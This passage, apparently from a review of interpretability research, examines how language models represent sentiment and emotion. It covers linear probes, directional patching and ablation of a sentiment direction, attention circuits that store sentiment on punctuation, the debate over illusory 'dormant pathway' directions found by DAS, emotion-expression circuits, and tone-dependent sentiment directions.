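The French example is more striking but much less rigorous. The researchers used the direction they found with English adjectives to colour the opening paragraphs of a French *Harry Potter*. In the middle layers of Pythia-2.8b, the colours made intuitive sense for phrases such as "gris et triste" (grey and sad) and "bon à rien" (good-for-nothing). The pattern did not appear in the first couple of layers, probably because the model splits many French words into fragments and has to combine them first. The researchers judged the colours by eye, on one passage, in a model that isn't very good at French. Some of the words, such as "sinistre", also resemble English ones, though that would not easily explain the result for "bon à rien".

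### Negation

A word's own sentiment can be misleading in context. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." and followed each word's score through the layers, using the direction they had found by clustering in the first layer. "Fail" and "doubt" started out negative and became positive after a few layers, while "like" changed from positive to negative. The model can make this correction because "never" comes before "fail", so attention heads can carry information from "never" to "fail".

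They repeated the measurement on 27 short examples, comparing the score of the negated word after layer 1 with its score after layer 10. The sign changed in all 27 examples with logistic regression, 26 with DAS, 26 with clustering, 24 with the difference of means and 21 with PCA. The evidence that negation reverses the sign is therefore fairly consistent across methods, but the typical size of the change varied more, from 44% of the original score for PCA to 107% for DAS.

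All 27 examples contained a negation, so the scores may change sign between early and late layers for a reason other than negation. For instance, a direction found in layer 1 may not mean the same thing in layer 10. "Like" and "fail" moved in opposite directions, which rules out a uniform shift but not a general reversal. Testing "You always fail" alongside "You never fail" would help show whether negation causes the change. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses that kind of comparison in newer models. It runs each prompt with and without the negation and subtracts the activations at matching tokens, which isolates the change that negation causes. However, its prompts test the choice of answer, not sentiment.

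Tigges and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that might do the correcting. The vectors that most MLP neurons write to the residual stream had little to do with the sentiment direction, but a few were fairly well aligned with it, and several of these responded to recognizable phrases:

| Neuron | Responds to |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, number 1605 | "hesitate" after a negation |
| Layer 5, number 671 | negative words after "didn't", "doesn't" and similar |
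| Layer 6, number 828 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| Layer 6, number 1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

They traced the first of these backwards by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if it is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". A neuron in layer 2 activates at "hesitate" after "always" but not after "not". Both feed into neuron 1605, which writes along the sentiment direction. The model seems to have a specific neuron for "not hesitate", a common phrase in recommendations, in addition to any general mechanism for negation. The researchers call these examples anecdotal. They selected the neurons for their alignment with the direction and left the full mechanism to future work.

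*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied negation more generally in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could complete this prompt by making all animals more likely and then making amphibians less likely, or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly makes other animals, such as mammals, more likely. The paper found evidence that the models do both but rely more on the second. Attention first moves information about "not" to the negated word, much like the "not hesitate" head in GPT-2 small. Attention modules in the middle layers then carry a combined representation to the end of the prompt.

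However, all six models they tested answered only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts correctly, where guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50%. Adding the negation shifted the logits toward the right answer in at least 95% of cases, but the shift was usually too small to be reliable. Some attention heads in later layers counteract this shift by promoting words associated with the negated concept. When the researchers stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from other tokens, Llama's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. These results show that a model can represent a negation correctly in its middle layers and still give the wrong answer. The prompts are about facts, though, and negated sentiment may be easier because phrases like "not bad" are common.

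### Probing layer by layer

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* used far more labelled text than the 55 adjectives. Di Palma and colleagues trained 12 kinds of classifier on the activations of three Llama models post-trained to follow instructions. They tested every layer on three collections of film reviews and on short texts labelled with six emotions. They also compared six ways of turning a text's activations into a single list of numbers. One used only the last token's activations, and the others pooled the activations of all the tokens, for example by averaging them or by joining the average, maximum and minimum of each coordinate end to end.

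The paper's conclusion that sentiment is clearest in the middle layers holds for the last token, but the best results with pooling tell a different story:

| Model and test | Last token: best layer | Accuracy | Pooled tokens: best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, SST | 8 of 16 | 93.52% | 10 | 94.50% |
| 1B, IMDB | 8 | 90.09% | 8 | 94.00% |
| 1B, six emotions | 7 | 68.30% | 1 | 78.80% |
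| 3B, SST | 13 of 28 | 95.22% | 5 | 95.94% |
| 3B, IMDB | 13 | 91.77% | 4 | 95.23% |
| 3B, six emotions | 4 | 69.40% | 1 | 82.20% |
| 8B, SST | 14 of 32 | 95.33% | 3 | 96.05% |
| 8B, IMDB | 11 | 92.73% | 4 | 95.79% |
| 8B, six emotions | 4 | 68.85% | 0 | 86.85% |

With pooled tokens, the two larger models were most accurate in the first few layers, but the middle layers were almost as good. On SST, layer 14 of the 8B model scored 95.99%, classifying one fewer sentence correctly than layer 3. Differences that small mean little, especially since the paper picks the best of hundreds of combinations by test accuracy.

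A likely explanation is that a probe with access to every token can add up the evidence itself, because words such as "dull" and "charming" are recognizable from the earliest layers. A probe on the last token can use that evidence only after the model's attention heads have moved it to the end of the text. The peak in the middle layers may therefore show where sentiment reaches the last token rather than where the model computes it.

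Results for emotions fit this explanation. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama at five depths and found that probes on its input embeddings performed at chance. The paper attributes this to the embeddings carrying no information about the text as a whole. Accuracy peaked halfway through the Llama and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. By contrast, Di Palma and colleagues got their best emotion result from pooled activations after a single transformer block.

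Much of what these probes detect is already in the words. In a test with ten emotions, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only word counts, giving more weight to rarer words. Guessing would score 10%, the word-count classifier scored 54.6%, and the probe scored 63.6%. The model's activations helped, but less than the probe's accuracy alone would suggest.

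Di Palma and colleagues also probed the 1B base model. It scored 93.08% on SST and 94.45% on IMDB, about the same as the post-trained version, so the model had learned most of this sentiment information from text prediction.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Asking the models directly gave worse results than probing them, particularly for the smallest model. The 1B model classified 72.1% of SST sentences correctly when asked, compared with 94.5% for the best probe. For the 8B model, the gap on SST was under three points. Part of the 1B model's gap could come from the probe's training on 6,920 labelled sentences, or from the model's trouble following the instruction to reply with "1" or "0". The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has the answer internally but fails to output it.

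A probe's accuracy can't show that the model's own predictions depend on the direction, and neither can agreement between methods. Khan and colleagues found that a probe using only eight emotion scores from Qwen2.5-0.5B classified 88.7% of tweets correctly, compared with about 53% for probes on random directions. Yet removing the emotion directions from the model lowered its own accuracy by only 2.4 points more than a random removal of the same size. The model may rely on these directions only a little, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

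The direction that a probe finds can also be a poor guide to what influences the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into smaller features of the model's activations. Removing features chosen partly by how strongly they were active changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the features best aligned with the probe.

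The gap between a direction's accuracy and its control over predictions also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to the broader category it belongs to. In two Llama models, the directions were fairly accurate and had a fair amount of control over the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B, they were often about as accurate but had only weak control. So even if a sentiment direction affects one model's predictions, a similar direction in another model may not.

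## Does the model use the sentiment direction, and by what path?

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses the sentiment direction by changing a text's score on it while the model ran and checking whether the prediction changed. They also looked for the attention heads that carry sentiment from words like "incredible" to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word.

### Swapping one score

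Their main test was directional patching, a form of activation patching that changes an activation along one direction and leaves everything else alone. Let h be an activation from the text the model is reading, g the activation at the same position in a text with the opposite sentiment, and d the sentiment direction. The patched activation is

h′ = h + ((g − h) · d)d

Suppose h = (4, 1), g = (−4, 3) and d = (1, 0). Then g − h is (−8, 2), and its dot product with d is −8, so

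h′ = (4, 1) + (−8, 0) = (−4, 1)

The patched activation has the other text's score on the sentiment direction d but keeps its original second coordinate. If the second coordinate reflects the film's genre, the later layers receive something like the activation of a negative review of the same kind of film. The rest of the model runs as usual, and if it doesn't use d, the model's answer should stay the same.

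Tigges and colleagues first tried this in Pythia-1.4b on the film-review template, with adjectives they hadn't used to find the directions. They then applied the directions found with the template to real review phrases from SST, adding "Review Sentiment:" after each phrase and comparing the logits for "Positive" and "Negative". They kept only phrases that the model already classified correctly, which removed 17% of the examples, and matched positive phrases with negative ones of the same length to make 460 pairs. Each patch changed a single layer.

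The table gives the share of answers that flipped and the average change in the logit difference. For the logit difference, 0% means no change and 100% means the model's preference reversed without getting weaker.

| Direction | Template: flipped | Template: logit change | SST: flipped | SST: logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 109.8% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 73.9% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
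| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 71.1% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| 2-means clustering | 72.7% | 67.2% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 62.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

All five directions did far better than a random one, so the model uses something along them. Just 55 adjectives in one artificial sentence were enough to find a direction that affects how the model classifies real reviews. But the effect on SST is modest for every method except DAS, which trains its direction to change the model's output. With the other four, at least 82% of the answers stayed the same. So either the model has other information about the sentiment of these phrases, or the four methods find only a rough version of the direction it uses.

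The figures are for the best layer in each case, so they somewhat overstate the effect. The flip rates on the template are all multiples of 1/22, so that test probably used few examples. On SST, patching worked best near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues would have expected the first or last layer to work best if the direction reflected only the fixed vectors of individual words.

### From the adjective to the prediction in GPT-2

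Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace how sentiment reaches the end of the text, which patching a whole layer doesn't show. Path patching changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other effects alone. The team started from the final prediction in GPT-2 small and worked backwards, using the film-review template, which ends "Conclusion: This movie is".

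Some attention heads at the final "is" read sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb. Other heads copy the sentiment to the second "movie", and a third group reads it from there. The full circuit has nine of the model's 144 heads. In the table, "7.1" means head 1 in layer 7, and layers and heads are both numbered from zero.

| Heads | Position where they write | Main positions they read |
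|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | second "movie" | adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | final "is" | second "movie" |
| 9.2 | final "is" | second "movie" and adjective |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | final "is" | adjective and verb |

The researchers first identified four heads, 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4, because patching any one of them reduced the logit difference by at least 5%. They then traced back from 8.5 and 9.2 to heads 7.1 and 7.5. Patching what 7.1 and 7.5 send through 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The same heads had no comparable effect through other positions, so the effect is specific to "movie" rather than shared by the many tokens that contain some sentiment. The remaining three heads appeared only when the researchers lowered the 5% threshold. GPT-2 small therefore does use a path through "movie", but that path accounts for a small part of the whole effect.

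Tigges and colleagues then checked how much of the circuit's effect depends on the sentiment direction. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of the answers and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of the answers and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. The sentiment direction therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the circuit's effect on the logit difference. The heads also pass on other information that helps the model choose between "great" and "terrible".

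### Sentiment on commas, periods and names

Tigges and colleagues call this kind of indirect path the "summarization motif". The model collects sentiment on a token with none of its own, such as a comma, a period or a name, and later attention heads read it there. They compare this to the special token that Google's BERT model uses to classify a text, though here no one designated a token for the purpose.

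The clearest evidence comes from the party story described earlier. The researchers gave it to Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model they tried that could do the task. In one version, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them, and the model has to continue "Jack feels very" with "excited" rather than "nervous". The story states each attitude in its own sentence, such as "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible."

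At the final "very", the most important heads read mostly from the two tokens just before it, the repeated "Jack" and "feels". At those two tokens, heads read mostly from the comma after "Jack loves parties". Sentiment therefore moves in at least three steps, from "loves" to the comma, from the comma to "Jack" and "feels", and from there to the prediction. Head 12.17 is responsible for much of the second step. Heads 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 take part in both the second and third steps, which is possible because each head runs at every token. Tigges and colleagues did not work out in detail how sentiment gets to the comma.

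Many attention heads may attend to commas without taking much information from them, so the researchers also measured the effect on the prediction. A head's attention pattern sets how much it takes from each earlier token, and each token's value vector determines what it takes. The researchers froze the attention patterns and replaced some of the value vectors with ones from a story in which the attitudes were reversed. If the patterns had not been frozen, replacing a comma's value vectors could also have reduced the model's attention to that comma.

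Replacing the value vectors for the phrases before the commas, such as "Jack loves parties", lowered the logit difference by 38%. Replacing only those for the commas and periods lowered it by 37%, and replacing both lowered it by 75%. In this task, punctuation mattered as much as the words that express the attitude. The revised paper repeats the experiment in six other models:

| Model | Phrases and punctuation | Phrases only | Punctuation only |
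|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% |

A change of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong answer on average. Punctuation had a substantial effect in every model, and in Mistral-7b its effect was about six times that of the phrases. Pythia-2.8b is the only model in which the separate effects of phrases and punctuation add up to the combined effect. In Qwen-7b, they add up to 68%, less than half of the combined effect. Each source may partly compensate for the loss of the other, so the figures for punctuation alone don't measure what share of the sentiment a model keeps there.

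Tigges and colleagues also tested whether distance matters. They shortened the opening to sentences like "John loves parties." and inserted irrelevant text, such as a description of John's red hat, after each one. They then divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the words before them.

| Irrelevant tokens | Effect of periods ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
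| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no extra text, the periods mattered less than a third as much as the phrases. With 22 extra tokens, they mattered 15% more than the phrases. The paper reports only this ratio, so it may have risen because the model reads less from distant words, not because it relies more on the periods. The longest insertion was only 22 tokens. The researchers suggest that the motif may matter more in models that handle long texts, but they call these results a first step.

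A plausible reason for the motif is that a comma or period often ends a clause. When it does, it is the first position from which a head can attend to the whole clause, including any negation. Later heads can then get the result from that one token instead of attending to several words again. The experimental results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Removing the direction

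Patching shows that changing the sentiment score can change the answer. To find out how well the model does without the score, Tigges and colleagues used a version of ablation that gives every text the same score, m, the average over the dataset:

h′ = h + (m − h · d)d

If m is 0.5 in the earlier example, (4, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) and (−4, 3) becomes (0.5, 3).

The experiment used Pythia-2.8b and SST reviews. It included only reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

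| What they ablated | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction at every token | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions at every token | less than 1% | more than 99% |
| DAS direction at commas | −18% | 82% |
| Whole activation at commas | −17% | 81% |

The abstract of the first version gives the same results as losses of 76% and 36% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Chance is 50%, so a model with 100% accuracy is 50 points above it. Ablating the direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, which is 76% of 50, and ablating it at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of 50. The revised abstract gives the accuracies after ablation, 62% and 82%, which are easier to understand.

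The commas' share of the direction's effect depends on the measure. It is 18/38, or 47%, for accuracy, but only 18/71, or about a quarter, for the logit difference. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so a small shift in the logit difference can lower it a lot if many reviews are borderline. Both versions conclude that commas account for nearly half of the effect, but "between a quarter and a half" would be a fairer summary.

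The last row of the table shows that replacing everything the model had stored at the commas did hardly more damage than removing only the sentiment direction there. Nearly all the information at commas that is useful for this task therefore seems to lie along that direction. The test included all commas, even those in lists or after a neutral opening.

Tigges and colleagues found a similar result with whole reviews. They took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews that the model classified correctly and ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the above-chance accuracy.

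Ablating the direction at every token includes the last one, where the model is about to answer "positive" or "negative". At that token, a direction trained to change the answer may capture the answer itself as well as the review's sentiment. The large drops to 62% and 57% could therefore overstate how much the model relies on the direction while processing the review, but the comma results don't have this problem.

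### Dormant pathways

Patching can also produce an activation that no real text would produce. In the first example, (−4, 1) combines one text's first coordinate with another's second, and perhaps no review has both. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can make a direction look important even if the model doesn't normally use it.

They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

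We now give the network an input of 1 and patch in an input of 5 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which ignores the third unit. The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and the activation for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The formula gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and moves it onto the dormant unit. We would see the same output if the direction carried the input.

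Ablation can mislead in the same way. Setting the score of (1, 0, 1) on that direction to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. This wrongly suggests that the ablation removed the only copy of the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary", and it uses the order of the names to do so. Earlier research had traced the heads involved and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed very little. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction among that MLP's neurons that seemed to carry information about which name came first. They compared it with a DAS direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Here the percentages are the share of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removes,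 so a figure above 100% means that the preference reverses.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. This kind of patching can't create an artificial combination of activations within the MLP. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the main name-selecting heads made little difference.

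MLP activations can contain more disconnected directions than the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. Information can also bypass an MLP through the residual stream, whereas all updates at a token pass through the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the problem, and later work such as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) has followed their advice to patch there.

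In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling such directions illusions, because they see them as simply a result of how networks distribute information. Nanda, who co-wrote the criticism, and Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, had both co-written the sentiment paper.

They argue mainly that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the tiny network, the third unit does carry the input, but removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching 5 into 1 with that vector gives an output of only 1.8.

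This counterexample depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one, as directional patching requires, gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes, contrary to the prediction in a footnote of the reply. But the misleading direction then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The tiny network therefore illustrates how a dormant pathway works, but it can't be used to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction take the role of the third unit. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream.

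Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the size of the effect. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also note that if a patch lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure in the table counts this as a loss of about 50%, although the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that removes half of the preference matters, and three of them would reverse the answer. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions in a test on facts, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues doubt that these directions would work on other pairs.

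Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the sentiment direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of the answers, close to the 74.8% in the original paper.

This is reassuring for the sentiment results, because Tigges and colleagues also looked for their directions in the residual stream. Some doubt about DAS remains, though, and they warn that it may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. DAS flipped about three times as many SST answers as the next best method. It may have found a direction closer to the one that later layers use, or it may have activated a pathway that ordinary reviews don't. The ablations also used the DAS direction, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

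The safest evidence therefore shows smaller effects. Four methods that did not use the model's output, and so could not search for a dormant pathway, found directions that flipped 12% to 17% of the SST answers. Replacing whole activations at commas, which requires no sentiment direction, lowered accuracy by 19 points. Together, these results show that the model uses sentiment along roughly this direction and stores some of it on punctuation, but how much it relies on the direction is less certain.

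Later work gives more reason to be careful with optimized directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a model's normal activations from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways and so support false claims about how the model works. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. On a task about gender, when the planted pathways showed up as unusual activity in single units, 81–100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through them. Most of its successes ran through them even when the researchers kept DAS away from the directions the model really used.

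Since the researchers put the pathways there, the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models. It does show that DAS tends to find them if they exist. Repeating the ablations with the difference of means, which is at least as easy to compute, would be a useful check on the sentiment results.

### Circuits for expressing emotions

The sentiment circuits help a model judge the attitude in a text. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked instead for circuits that make a model express an emotion in its own replies. They studied six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust) in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model.

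Wang and colleagues began with 480 short descriptions of everyday events, which GPT-4o-mini wrote without using emotion words. The descriptions covered 160 situations, such as handing in a report at work, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. The model read each description six times, each time with an instruction to reply in a different emotion, such as "Always reply in anger". Wang and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, subtracted the average over the six emotions, and averaged the differences across all the events. This gave a direction for each emotion in each layer.

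They looked for the components that move activations along these directions. They ranked the MLP neurons with the calculation described earlier. They ranked the attention heads by how much the emotion score fell when they set each head's output to zero. As with the neurons, removing the top few heads per layer caused most of the drop. They also made small changes to the activations at each of the model's 56 attention and MLP sublayers and measured how far the final state moved. For each emotion, they built a circuit of 560 neurons and heads, with more components from the sublayers that moved the final state most.

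To test the circuits, Wang and colleagues removed the instruction about emotion and added each emotion's typical activation pattern to the components in that emotion's circuit. They used 480 new descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion. It found a match in 99.65% of replies, compared with 91.22% when they instead added the emotion directions to the residual stream. The gap was largest for surprise, where the rates were 100% and 67.71%.

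The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.056) but many heads (0.454). The paper takes this as a sign that heads carry emotion in general and neurons make it specific. Chance could explain part of the contrast. Each layer of this model has 24 heads and 8,192 neurons, so two circuits that each take about ten heads from a layer will share several even if the heads are chosen at random.

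The instruction names the emotion, so differences in activation could come from that word as well as from the emotion mechanism. Wang and colleagues overlook this in a summary on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. They argue there that the differences can come only from the emotion mechanism because the descriptions contain no emotion words. The directions already separated the six emotions perfectly in the first layer, which suggests that they partly reflect the word "anger" or "fear" itself. Still, the circuits worked without the instruction, so the directions must contain more than the emotion word.

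The judge also answered a yes-or-no question about one emotion at a time. A reply that was both angry and disgusted could count as a success for either, so 99.65% doesn't mean a reader could tell which of the six emotions the researchers had chosen. The new descriptions came from the same procedure as the originals, which makes them a fairly easy test of generalization. The paper notes that it covers only English and six emotions, and that further training might change the circuits.

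The results were much weaker in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even at double strength, the circuits succeeded only 66.18% of the time on average, ranging from 18.33% for anger to 100% for disgust. The evidence that certain attention heads play a special role is also weak in this model. Zeroing the top head in each layer lowered the emotion score by 62 to 153, depending on the emotion, but zeroing a random head in each layer lowered it by 129. The evidence for neurons is much stronger. Zeroing the top two neurons in each layer lowered the score by 71 to 200, while zeroing two random ones lowered it by only 0.27.

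These circuits also show less about the path than the sentiment circuits do. Wang and colleagues identify which components to change at the last token but don't trace which earlier tokens those components read from. The GPT-2 circuit is smaller and concerns a single artificial sentence, but it connects particular words to the prediction through identified heads.

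## Is one direction enough to describe sentiment?

A sentiment direction gives each text a single score, so a furious complaint and a resigned one might get the same score even though they differ in ways that affect the text that follows. Tigges and colleagues extended their swapping experiment in Pythia-1.4b to see whether more dimensions would help. They used DAS, the method that trains a direction to change the model's output, to train two or three perpendicular directions together, then swapped a text's scores on all of them at once.

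| Dimensions | Template: flipped | Template: logit change | SST: flipped | SST: logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 109.8% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 110.4% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 110.2% | 39.4% | 35.9% |

Extra dimensions strengthened the effect on the training prompts, made little difference with new adjectives in the same template, and weakened the effect on real review phrases from SST. A search over planes should do at least as well in training as a search over single directions, since every direction lies in some plane. The weaker effect on SST suggests that the extra dimensions fit quirks of the 55 training adjectives. But the training prompts differed only in whether the reviewer liked the film, so the experiment was unlikely to find a second kind of sentiment.

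Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that the model uses for different tasks. They suspected that the direction would split into more specific features.

They also asked whether the model has one axis with two ends or separate directions for positive and negative. Besides the sentiment direction, they found a direction that corresponds to emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If we call the charge direction c and the sentiment direction s, then

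p = c + s and n = c − s

are a positive and a negative direction. Starting from p and n, we can recover c and s just as easily, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Either way, there are two dimensions. A neutral word and a word that mixes pleasure and pain could both score zero on s and still differ on c.

### The same event in different tones

A better test would vary how a text expresses its sentiment while keeping the subject fixed. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o outlined everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and then wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). After filtering, 221 events remained, for a total of 3,536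 texts (221 events × 2 outcomes × 8 versions).

In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation. The formal complaint describes the change as "inadequately communicated", while the casual one mentions "a confusing message". A human annotator checked 80 items without seeing the labels and identified the intended tone or audience every time.

Du and colleagues ran the texts through post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each event and each tone or audience, they subtracted the activation for the negative text from the activation for the positive one:

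Δ = h(positive) − h(negative)

They added up these differences over 155 training events and scaled the sum to length one, which gave a shared sentiment direction B. They then removed B from each difference in 33 test events:

R = Δ − (Δ · B)B

The table gives medians across layers. Alignment is the cosine similarity between B and the average difference in the test events. The last two columns describe individual differences.

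| Model | Activation used | Alignment, tone | Alignment, audience | Share of squared length along B | Length left without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | average over tokens | 0.962 | 0.969 | 18.8% | 89.9% |
| Mistral | average over tokens | 0.965 | 0.966 | 18.0% | 90.4% |
| Gemma | average over tokens | 0.968 | 0.963 | 17.2% | 90.9% |
| Llama | last token | 0.957 | 0.966 | 24.4% | 86.8% |
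| Mistral | last token | 0.953 | 0.960 | 19.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemma | last token | 0.975 | 0.975 | 30.1% | 83.3% |

The alignments make B look like an almost complete description of sentiment, but B accounts for less than a third of any typical difference. Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 1 and a remainder of length 2 at right angles to it. The shared part then makes up 1/5, or 20%, of the squared length, and a single difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the shared direction. If we average n differences whose remainders point in unrelated directions, the shared part keeps its length, but the remainder shrinks to about 2/√n. The cosine becomes

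1/√(1 + 4/n)

The test events provide 33 × 4 = 132 differences for tone, which gives a cosine of about 0.985. If the four versions of each event had the same remainder, only 33 differences would be independent, and the cosine would be about 0.94. The reported alignments fall between these values. We should therefore expect a high cosine between averages even when the direction describes individual texts poorly.

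The 70% to 83% that B misses is not all sentiment, because the good and bad versions of an event differ in more than attitude. For example, a sentence about a clear message and one about a confusing message describe different situations and use different words. Much of the remainder probably reflects such details, which change from one event to the next.

### How much of the remainder depends on tone?

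To test whether the remainders also contain something systematic, Du and colleagues averaged them for each tone in the training events. They checked whether a remainder from a new event was closest to the average for its own tone. As a baseline, they shuffled the tone labels within each event. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and by 5 to 33 points for audience.

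This is a demanding test because the subtraction in Δ cancels anything that formal wording adds equally to praise and complaint. The remainders can reveal tone only if the difference between praise and complaint changes with tone. Vocabulary alone could produce such a change, without any more abstract link between tone and sentiment. For example, an enthusiastic writer may choose between "thrilled" and "a real letdown", and a restrained one between "satisfactory" and "somewhat limited".

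Four averages span at most three dimensions once they are centred. Two dimensions accounted for 90% to 95% of the variation among them, and the pattern was similar when the researchers estimated it from the training events and the test events separately. These percentages again describe averages, so they don't measure how much of an individual remainder depends on tone.

Du and colleagues also erased the three tone dimensions from the test remainders, and their measures of tone fell to between 46% and 54% of the original values. Erasing the audience dimensions lowered the measures of audience to between 54% and 64%. Erasing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They erased the dimensions from recorded activations, not while a model was running, so the result shows where the information is but not whether the models use it.

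### Changing the tone and keeping the sentiment

To test whether Llama uses directions for specific tones, Du and colleagues steered the model with them. They computed each direction by averaging the activations for that tone, subtracting the average over all four tones, and removing the component along B. They then prompted the model to describe an event in one tone and added the direction for a different tone in layer 20. The intervention was strong, since the added vector was about 78% as long as the activation itself.

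The researchers kept the 152 of 160 prompts for which the unsteered model had followed the requested tone. GPT-4o then compared each steered sentence with four alternatives, generated with no steering, a random direction, an unrelated tone or the opposite tone.

| Requested tone → steered tone | Wins / ties / losses | Kept the requested sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| formal → casual | 158 / 0 / 2 | 40 of 40 |
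| casual → formal | 160 / 0 / 0 | 40 of 40 |
| restrained → enthusiastic | 128 / 29 / 3 | 39 of 40 |
| enthusiastic → restrained | 118 / 1 / 9 | 31 of 32 |

Steering won 92.8% of the comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered sentences kept the requested sentiment. The win rate was 93.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The weakest result was 22 wins, one tie and nine losses, for restrained sentences compared with sentences steered toward an unrelated tone.

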